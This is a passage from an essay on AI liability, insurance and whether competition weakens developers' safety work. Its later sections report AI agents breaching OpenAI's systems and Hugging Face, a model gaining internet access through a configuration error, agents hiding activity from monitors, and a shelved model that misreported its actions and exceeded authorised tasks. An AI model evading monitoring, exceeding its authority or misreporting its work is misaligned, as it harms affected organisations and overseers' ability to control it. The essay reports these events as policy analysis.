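Ball concludes that a company has "little incentive" to prevent catastrophes if doing so is expensive now. Baker thinks this is overstated, and his calculation supports that view because the company still spends more than a third of the ideal amount. But the calculation covers only prevention. The company has no financial reason to limit the damage from a disaster, because it loses everything whether the damage is $5 trillion or $1 trillion. A judgment-proof developer may therefore neglect measures that limit damage, such as a way to shut down a misused model quickly, even more than measures that prevent an attack.

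A company becomes less judgment-proof as it grows. Anthropic's November 2026 share offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, which raises the upper limit in Ball's example from 16% to 30%. A start-up with a dangerous model and few assets has much less to lose.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reaches a more reassuring conclusion by asking whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most any company can insure. In 2025, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many AI start-ups probably couldn't. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and he thinks the race for market share is at least as serious a problem. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion in a single day, so it could now pay that much too.

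But Ball's disaster is 250 times as large, and exceeds the roughly $1.1 trillion that all American property and casualty insurers together had available to absorb losses. The biggest developers can therefore pay for an ordinary industrial disaster, but neither they nor their insurers can pay for the worst cases. The law professor Gabriel Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). His examples include extinction, disasters that destroy the courts, and accidents that kill a million people.

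### New rules on liability and audits

The European Union has made some of these suits easier to win. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and for the first time it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove negligence. Two other rules help when a model is opaque. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

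The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to business property, which would make up much of the cost of a large cyberattack. A company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could use that defense when a model has an ability that nobody anticipated. The European Commission withdrew a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from regulating AI.

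American software companies can still limit their liability through terms of use that customers have little power to negotiate, as Ball explains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. These terms generally don't bind people who never agreed to them, so liability could in principle protect bystanders better than customers, whereas the market protects customers better.

American states have mostly moved toward disclosure and audits. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm done by their models. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, and OpenAI took in that much every 13 minutes at its third-quarter pace.

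Illinois's SB 315 would go further by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly outside audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor of the bill, and a state senate committee passed it unanimously, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily. OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which critics said gave developers almost complete legal protection in exchange for very little transparency. New York dropped an audit requirement from its RAISE Act after the industry objected.

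As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the state license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defense against some injury suits.

Audits can help others make a developer pay for harm, though they don't do so on their own. If a company ignored an auditor's warning about a fault, a victim has much better evidence of negligence. The same information would help an insurer decide what to charge. In May 2026, Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, called for Congress to make such audits mandatory, according to X-Risk Daily.

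### Insurers as private regulators

When a company buys liability insurance, the insurer pays for the harm and so has a reason to prevent it. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, require safeguards, and refuse to pay if they break the terms of the policy. Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI risks, believes this pressure could correct several of the failures that competition causes.

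Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, it expects to lose $20 million a year, so halving the risk is worth $10 million a year to it. If the law required it to insure against the full $20 billion, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $200 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $100 million a year. The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, since most of the losses it covers would otherwise fall on other people.

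Insurers can also pay for research that no single developer would fund. In the earlier example, a $10 million safety method saved each of four developers $4 million. An insurer that covered all four would save $16 million in claims, so it would pay for the method and require all four to use it. Trout (2026) makes the same point about fire in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. A fireproof house also protects the houses next to it, which matters little to its owner but a great deal to a company that insures the whole street.

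This works best when one insurer covers the whole industry. If there are several, one can wait for another to pay for a safety improvement, then offer the safer customers a lower price. But under a negligence rule, a single insurer may prefer to leave the standard of care low, because if better methods raise the standard that courts expect, its customers become liable for more accidents. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability.

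He recommends a narrow requirement for only the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of insurance for specific catastrophes, with no exclusions for common causes such as failures of critical infrastructure. They couldn't meet the requirement with captives, which are insurers that a firm owns and that cover only that firm. A captive's losses fall on its owner, so it adds little outside discipline. A broad requirement with low coverage limits would achieve much less, because insurers would compete on price and learn about the risk only after losses occurred.

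Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer this much cover. Trout's conversations with them suggest that a few would insure a developer's catastrophic risks for up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects almost nobody to offer much more than $500 million.

His preferred solution is for the developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. The alternative is a pool that the government forces insurers to create. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and use peer pressure on careless ones. His proposal depends on no single company controlling the mutual's board. But there would be only a handful of members, and they might agree to go easy on one another. The careful ones would also have to keep paying for an inspector who could inconvenience them too.

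The $2 billion would cover only 0.04% of the damage in Ball's example. The requirement therefore makes much more sense as a way to give an outside body a financial reason to inspect developers than as a way to compensate victims of the worst disasters.

### Lessons from cyber insurance

Governments have hoped for this kind of private regulation before. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find out how to expand the cyber insurance market, expecting insurers to discover which defenses worked and reward companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little to improve security.

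Insurers had poor data, because most victims didn't have to report attacks and hackers changed their methods from year to year. They also couldn't easily judge a customer's defenses. They could learn from a questionnaire that a company encrypted its data, but not that it had done so badly. Most insurers therefore based prices on a customer's revenue and industry. They didn't expect the sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Some insurers provided lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the customer so that the findings couldn't become evidence in court. This also made it harder to learn from the attack.

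Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, since models are harder to assess than ordinary computer systems and change faster. In the $200 million example, a developer whose premium depends only on its revenue saves nothing by halving its risk, whereas without insurance it would have saved $10 million. Crudely priced insurance can therefore leave a developer with less reason to be careful than it would have without insurance, a problem known as moral hazard. The insurer can reduce the problem by making the developer pay part of each loss. If the developer had to pay the first $1 billion, halving the risk would again be worth $5 million to it.

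Trout replies that even crude premiums rise as a company deploys its systems more widely, so they discourage reckless expansion. Such premiums could slow a race between developers, but they penalise careful and careless developers equally. More convincingly, he argues that insurers can set conditions even when they can't set accurate prices. Cyber insurers now commonly require customers to use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity at login, and they scan customers' systems continuously. An AI insurer could similarly hire people to attack a model before agreeing to cover it.

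He also cites nuclear power as a precedent. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the estimate in a government report was one per 20,000 years. The insurers were much closer to the actual rate, despite having very little data. But reactor designs change little over decades, while a frontier developer may replace its main model several times a year.

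Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an industry assessment in which generative AI fails three of the nine usual tests of insurability and has difficulty meeting another five. The most basic failure is that insurers can't see which models a customer uses, how it uses them, or whether its safeguards exist. Insurers also fear very large losses. According to Econofact, Anthropic has reportedly used some of its own money for its $1.5 billion settlement.

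Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries that AI risks can't be insured are exaggerated. Existing policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning them, and cyber insurance also began with a few small products before growing into a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They are probably right about isolated mistakes, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice. A fault in a widely used model is harder to insure because it could affect thousands of customers at once.

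The loss of insurance isn't necessarily bad for safety. A developer with plenty of assets and no insurance pays for its own accidents, so it avoids the moral hazard that insurance can create. Its business customers may also demand better proof of safety if they can't insure against its mistakes. The danger comes mainly from developers that have neither insurance nor enough money to pay for the harm they cause.

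### Ways to repair the incentive

Several proposals are meant to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Weil would let courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that, on average, 1,000 of these smaller accidents happened for each disaster like Ball's. If the developer could pay only $400 billion of the $5 trillion, courts could recover the remaining $4.6 trillion by adding $4.6 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. This assumes that such accidents precede disasters and that courts can estimate the ratio. US law is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. If a smaller accident did $10 million of damage, the added $4.6 billion would be 460 times the harm.

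The government could instead charge for the risk in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state insure developers against disasters that no company can cover and charge them a fee based on their risk. In Baker's version of Ball's example, if the 1 in 10,000 chance is per year, the fee for the uncovered part would be $460 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $230 million a year. A government backstop without such a fee would weaken developers' incentive to reduce the risk, because taxpayers would carry it for nothing.

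The probability is hard to estimate. Trout would survey experts, including people at the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and the method pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy, but it can't make the experts well informed. If their estimate is off by a factor of ten, the fee is either $46 million or $4.6 billion.

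In a plan he summarised for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer can't fully pay for a disaster it caused, the other frontier developers jointly cover the rest. State insurance guaranty associations cover the claims of failed insurers in a similar way. He explains in Lawfare that this would give each developer a financial reason to watch its rivals. The plan assumes that developers can see inside one another's companies, and that the other developers would still be worth enough to pay after a disaster that might crash every AI company's share price.

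AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bringing in outside investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest in normal years and lose money for their buyers if a defined disaster happens. Each developer would pay a basic interest rate plus a surcharge that depended on its safety practices. The surcharge would reward real safety only if someone could measure it, and insurers lack the information to do so.

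Ball's own proposal gives up some liability in return for supervision. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that the federal government would license private organisations to set safety standards, and developers that chose to meet them would be protected from suits over customers' misuse of their models. The effect depends on how strict the standards are. The firm that bore a quarter of the harm in the earlier example spent $4 million on safety and expected to pay another $5 million for accidents. It would therefore accept any standard that cost less than $9 million in exchange for complete protection. It would accept one requiring $8 million of spending, which would cut expected harm from $20 million to about $11 million, but it would prefer one requiring only $2 million, which would raise expected harm to $33 million.

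Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who both worked on OpenAI's 2019 analysis, describe a broader system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set target results, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest methods that worked. This could attract expertise that governments struggle to hire. But developers would choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to notice poor results and withdraw licences. If a disaster might happen only once in 10,000 years, there could be no poor results to notice for a very long time, even if a regulator was careless.

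Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel propose positive incentives in *Racing to Safety* (2024), which would use tax policy to reward developers for safety. A tax credit that repaid a share *t* of safety spending would lead the firm that bears a quarter of the harm to minimise

(1 − *t*)*s* + 25/(1 + *s*).

The developer would spend the ideal $9 million if the credit rate *t* were 75%. In general, the credit has to equal the share of the harm that the firm doesn't bear, which is at least 84% in Ball's example. A credit works even if the developer could never pay for a disaster, because it subsidizes safety spending before anything goes wrong. However, the tax office would have to distinguish safety work from product development, because a 75% credit would give a developer a strong incentive to label the training that makes its chatbot more helpful as safety research.

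## Whether competition changes what developers do about safety

If the underfunding claim is right, developers should spend less on safety, or give it up sooner, when rivals are close. This is hard to test because safety spending is difficult to separate from product development. A test would require several years of comparable spending data from each developer, but the public data are sparse and use different definitions.

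### What developers spend

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column. They made up 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. It isn't clear which jobs she included, and a count that includes staff who deal with abusive users will be much larger than one limited to alignment researchers.

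Developers also vary widely around the average. Mentat cites reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* attributes the same figure to Zico Kolter, who described the company's safety teams during the trial of Elon Musk's suit against it. The figure includes people who build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate problems, so only some of the 200 do research.

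*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 620 full-time technical safety staff across the whole field, including nonprofits. Olson's count for the four companies equals 60% of that total, but she probably used a different definition, and readers of the analysis disputed how it counted staff at the large developers.

The companies could resolve this but mostly haven't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

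There is no earlier count made the same way, so it is unclear whether the 3.4% is rising or falling. OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If its total staff doubled while its safety staff grew by half, the safety share would fall by a quarter even though more people worked on safety.

Even less is known about how much developers spend on safety. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs, with no category for safety. Anthropic's prospectus didn't give a figure for safety either. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At that rate, even if Anthropic's safety budget doubled every year, it would halve each year relative to spending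 on computing.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has promised $25 billion for curing disease and for what it calls AI resilience, with at least $1 billion to follow within a year of March 2026. Some of this will pay for independent testing and safety research. But it can't simply be added to the company's safety budget, because it comes from the foundation and an unknown share will go to medical research.

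In 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised computing power.

More recently, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that automated monitoring of the company's riskier training runs and tests uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* attributes about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 to research and training. If the monitored work made up half of that, or a quarter of the total, monitoring would add about 5% to OpenAI's total computing.

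Published research covers a longer period but is a poor measure of investment in safety. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Lennart Finke had an AI model classify 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind based on their titles. By 2025, the share about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen markedly at Anthropic. Competition intensified for all three, so it can't by itself explain why their shares moved in different directions.

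However, Finke's count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety work appears. Companies also don't publish most of their research on making models more capable. If a company that has been publishing ten safety papers and ten capability papers withholds five of the capability papers, the safety share of its published papers rises from 50% to 67% without any extra safety work.

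### Disbanded teams and shorter tests

OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leader, Ilya Sutskever, quit. OODA Loop's *OpenAI begins training next AI model as it battles safety concerns* (2024) notes that the company was competing with Google and xAI at the time. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, left at the end of that year, after the company had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports that she testified OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization". Kolter replied that other teams had taken over some of the disbanded teams' research.

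A struggle for control of OpenAI could also have weakened its safety teams, even if the company had had no rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He was worried before the board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but the removal of three safety-minded directors afterwards convinced him. Both former employees had left unhappy, and Campbell testified in a suit brought by the owner of a competitor.

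The evidence on testing time is more direct. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. The company attributed the change to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, developers reported the longest time any outside tester had with a model before release. Two chose "more than two weeks" when they could have chosen "more than three weeks". That is longer than a few days but far less than the six months OpenAI spent on all its safety work for GPT-4, although the survey covered only outside testing.

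Shorter tests don't always mean less testing. A developer that tests six small upgrades a year for two weeks each does 12 weeks of testing, more than one that tests a single model for eight weeks. But some dangers take a long time to find, and six short tests may all miss the same one.

OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after OpenAI's own staff were widely using the model. This timing matters more than it once did, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal OpenAI test, with no customer involved.

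Several safety reports have arrived late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 more than a month after the release. More recently, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it and had left this out of the model card.

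Publishing a finished report takes almost no effort, so a late report suggests that the company released the model before the report was ready. This fits the account of a race, but it doesn't prove that the tests were poor.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment comes from Anthropic. In its safety framework, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic won't pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

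Semafor reported in its headline that Anthropic had eased its restrictions "to avoid slowing development". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that he saw little sense in restricting Anthropic alone while its competitors pressed ahead. The company thus named competition as the reason, whereas outsiders have to guess how much competition mattered in the team departures at OpenAI.

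The new rule resembles the version of the 2016 race model in which every team knows every team's capability. In that version, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

Other developers have done much the same. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, which the institute's reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Amodei hoped that one company's framework would lead others to strengthen theirs, but on this point all four companies' frameworks became weaker.

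Conditional pledges, in which each company promises to be careful as long as the others are, can keep them all in the better outcome of a stag hunt. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals have been careless or its own lead is too small. Anthropic's old pledge had a similar weakness, since Anthropic judged whether its own safeguards were adequate. The change in wording may therefore have affected Anthropic's conduct less than it affected what rivals could expect of the company.

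### OpenAI's summer pause

Six months later, two developers stopped some of their training. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems, and shut down the service that let models run code during training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. It says meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

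OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers during its two-week pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, it added restrictions to its Astra model, which showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

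These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers had found other uses for the chips. Moving work to less dangerous models reduces the immediate risk, but the company gives up much less of its competitive position than the word "pause" suggests.

The breach gave OpenAI several reasons to act. It involved Hugging Face and four other services, so OpenAI risked lawsuits and lost customers, though its revenue kept growing. The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems. A company benefits directly from preventing that, so this part of safety is a private good.

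OpenAI was also following its own rules. Its framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, and OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but its penalties are tiny compared with the cost of idle chips.

A letter from employees may also have affected how long the later restrictions lasted. The Rundown AI's *Pacing comes to the AI frontier* points out that, a month before OpenAI announced the pause, over a thousand employees of the leading developers had asked for a way to slow down. The letter didn't start the pause, because the first restrictions came eight days before the employees published it.

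OpenAI's leaders say they were worried about the danger itself. In EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman says that capabilities had begun to advance faster than the company's ability to make them safe. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. But Pachocki also thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for AI defenses against other AI, so fear of harm can lead a developer to speed up as well as slow down.

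Before the breach, OpenAI didn't monitor all the training runs and tests in which models used tools. It now accepts a 20% overhead to do so. Either OpenAI learned something about the risk from the breach, or it already knew enough but didn't think monitoring was worth the overhead while nothing had gone wrong. The underfunding claim predicts the second explanation, but the pause is consistent with both.

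### What Anthropic and Meta held back

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had become the second leading developer to reveal a pause. Anthropic said in its own post that it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks and halted hacking tests by outside evaluators. Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, so it too was reacting to accidents that could bring lawsuits and bad publicity.

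Halting outside tests prevents another accident during testing, but it also leaves the developer knowing less about what its model can do. A measure of safety investment that counted every halt as caution would overlook that loss in this case.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in the same summer, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. But this wasn't the kind of cooperation Askell and colleagues describe. Neither company could have relied on the other, because a company can't match a rival's pause if it learns about it afterwards. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August.

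Meta's case is harder to judge. If it delayed one of its Muse models for the safety and security reasons Mark Zuckerberg gave in September, the delay supports the view that a company will hold back without an agreement. But that explanation also helps Meta argue against rules it doesn't want, and a company that is behind can have ordinary reasons to delay, such as a model that isn't good enough to sell.

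### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and most other work in which those models used tools. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It reported that agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

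OpenAI made that decision itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI risks, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes when they reported their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

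The September incident was much smaller than the July breach, yet OpenAI's response covered more of its work. The company had become more cautious over two months in which its sales grew quickly, so a loss of customers probably doesn't explain the change. It may, however, have feared that a second public breach would hurt sales or prompt action from regulators. The pause may also have cost little, because it lasted only 11 days and the company kept selling its existing models.

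On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there’s a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

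Of all these decisions, this one fits the market view best. OpenAI meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, where the model would handle longer tasks with less supervision and its faults would hurt customers. The wish to protect sales could alone explain why OpenAI shelved it.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least among the models mentioned earlier, according to Gray Swan's tracker. If OpenAI used the delay to fix the faults, the product may have become both safer and easier to sell. The episode provides much less evidence about whether OpenAI would give up sales to protect people who aren't its customers.

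### Why a pause can't show what competition did

All these developers held back despite having close rivals, so extreme versions of the underfunding claim, in which competition forces every company to continue whatever the danger, are wrong. But examples of pauses can't disprove the more plausible version, that competition makes pauses shorter and rarer.

Suppose that a pause of *t* weeks leaves a developer with expected accident costs of *B*/(1 + *t*), and that each week of delay costs it *k* in lost profit. It minimises

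*kt* + *B*/(1 + *t*),

which gives (1 + *t*)² = *B*/*k*. Let a week's delay cost $100 million if there are no close rivals and $400 million if there are, because customers leave. Before an accident, managers put *B* at $1.6 billion. Afterwards they put it at $6.4 billion.

| | No close rivals | Close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| After the accident | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |

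The company with close rivals would have paused for seven weeks without them. Outsiders would see its pauses lengthen from one week to three, and might conclude that competition does no harm. They also can't learn much from the length of a pause, since three weeks is the best choice both for an alarmed company with rivals and for a calmer one without them.

The same problem weakens the evidence of erosion. Developers may have shortened testing because competitors were close, because they had automated it, or because they had learned which tests mattered. Outsiders also hear mainly about the pauses that companies choose to announce and the failures that former staff or journalists make public, and rarely about quiet delays or skipped tests that had no consequences.

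### Comparisons that could help

The most useful comparison would follow one developer as its competition changed. Google's response to ChatGPT comes close. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 increased the pressure on Google without making Google's own models more dangerous. In January 2023, the New York Times described internal Google plans to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in releasing AI products and to speed up its reviews.

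Even so, the launch may have changed more than competition. Google also learned from it that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, which would have made releasing one seem less risky. A better study would compare Google with a developer that faced the same change in public attitudes but no new rival.

Suppose a surprise launch threatens a company that sells coding models, and its average testing time falls from eight weeks to five. Over the same period, a company that makes image models and faces no new rival cuts its testing from eight weeks to seven, because both have better tools. The estimated effect of the new competition is

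(5 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −2 weeks.

This comparison works only if testing at the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. There are also so few frontier developers that one unusual company could reverse the result. Researchers would therefore need to study many launches and know when each developer began and finished its tests, but developers rarely publish those dates.

Another approach compares leading developers with those behind them. In the 2016 model, weaker teams take larger risks when each team knows only its own capability. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades loosely fit that pattern. In July 2026, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral each got an F. Over the previous half-year, xAI and DeepSeek had each fallen from a D, though Meta, also behind the leaders, had improved from a D to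 a D+.

The pattern has other explanations. Leading companies have more money for safety teams, and developers are based in countries with different laws. If safety attracts customers and skilled researchers, careful companies will tend to become leaders, as the market view predicts. Grades from a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations, but tracking developers that lose their lead could, because the race account predicts that their safety effort will fall soon afterwards.

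Anthropic's new policy makes it a good candidate for such a test, because the company has said its willingness to pause depends on its lead over competitors. Outsiders would need to know how large Anthropic thought its lead was each time it considered a pause, including when it decided not to.

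## What other industries show

Frontier AI has few developers and a short history, so both sides also cite evidence from older industries, where researchers can compare decades of accidents with sales, share prices and regulations.

### Airlines

The deregulation of US airlines was close to an experiment on whether competition erodes safety. In 1978 the government stopped controlling fares and routes but kept its safety rules and inspectors, so airlines suddenly had to compete on price. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, reports that accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before, about what the earlier trend would have predicted. In a separate count, accidents that began with an equipment failure, which should have become more common if airlines had skimped on maintenance, fell by 71%.

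Rose studied 35 airlines over about three decades and found that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, it had about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest for small and mid-size airlines, perhaps because the largest airlines could borrow more easily and regulators may have watched them more closely. Competition therefore seems to threaten safety most at firms that are struggling to survive.

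Stricter rules seem to have helped where safety was worst. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its requirements for small commuter airlines in 1978, and the death rate among their passengers fell by more than half over the following years.

Customers and investors punish an airline for a crash, but not severely. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that an airline's shares fell by a statistically significant amount that was small compared with the crash's cost to society. Rose reports their figures for 62 crashes with passengers on board, after which shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Rose also reports their finding that airlines lost almost no traffic after a crash before deregulation, but perhaps 10% to 15% of one month's traffic once the industry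 was deregulated.

Suppose a crash kills 100 people and each life is worth $3 million. The deaths alone cost $300 million, and the airline's shareholders lose 4% of that. In the earlier worked example, a firm that bears 4% of the harm spends $1 million on safety when $9 million would be best. Part of the shareholders' loss comes from higher insurance premiums. Rose reports that after crashes caused by pilot error, the higher premiums add up to about $10 million, a third to a half of the fall in the airline's value.

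A crash can also hurt competitors. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a study from Taiwan in which an airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash, while demand for other airlines temporarily fell 5%. If the airline that crashed had a quarter of the market, its rivals would account for about 40% of the monthly loss in traffic.

Small reactions don't prove that reputation is unimportant. Rose points out that nobody expects flying to be free of risk, so a single crash may not change passengers' opinion of an airline. Airlines might also avoid cutting corners because customers would leave if they found out, and researchers would then rarely see customers leave for that reason.

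The evidence on aircraft makers is equally ambiguous. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that a maker lost an average of $21.3 million in value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and attributed part of the loss to market forces. Much of that average may come from the crash of a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in Chicago in 1979. The company lost about 10% of its value after the crash and another 10% when the FAA grounded the model. When another DC-10 crashed in Iowa ten years later and the FAA didn't ground the model, the company's shares hardly moved. Investors may have worried more about what the regulator would do than about passengers avoiding the aircraft.

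Airlines rarely split into safer, more expensive carriers and less safe, cheaper ones, although economic theory predicts that they would do so to avoid a price war. Savage's explanation is that passengers can't tell how safe most airlines are, so they won't pay more for a safer one. A careless airline can also save money for years before crashes reveal its poor safety.

Flying nevertheless became extremely safe. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Passengers dread plane crashes, and the press covers them heavily. In one year, the *New York Times* ran 138 front-page stories about commercial jets for every 1,000 deaths they caused, compared with 0.02 for every 1,000 cancer deaths. Rose suggests this preoccupation may ultimately explain the airlines' high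 standards. Airlines also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. Anyone in the aviation system can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and safety scientists search the combined data for signs of future accidents (University of North Dakota, 2025).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

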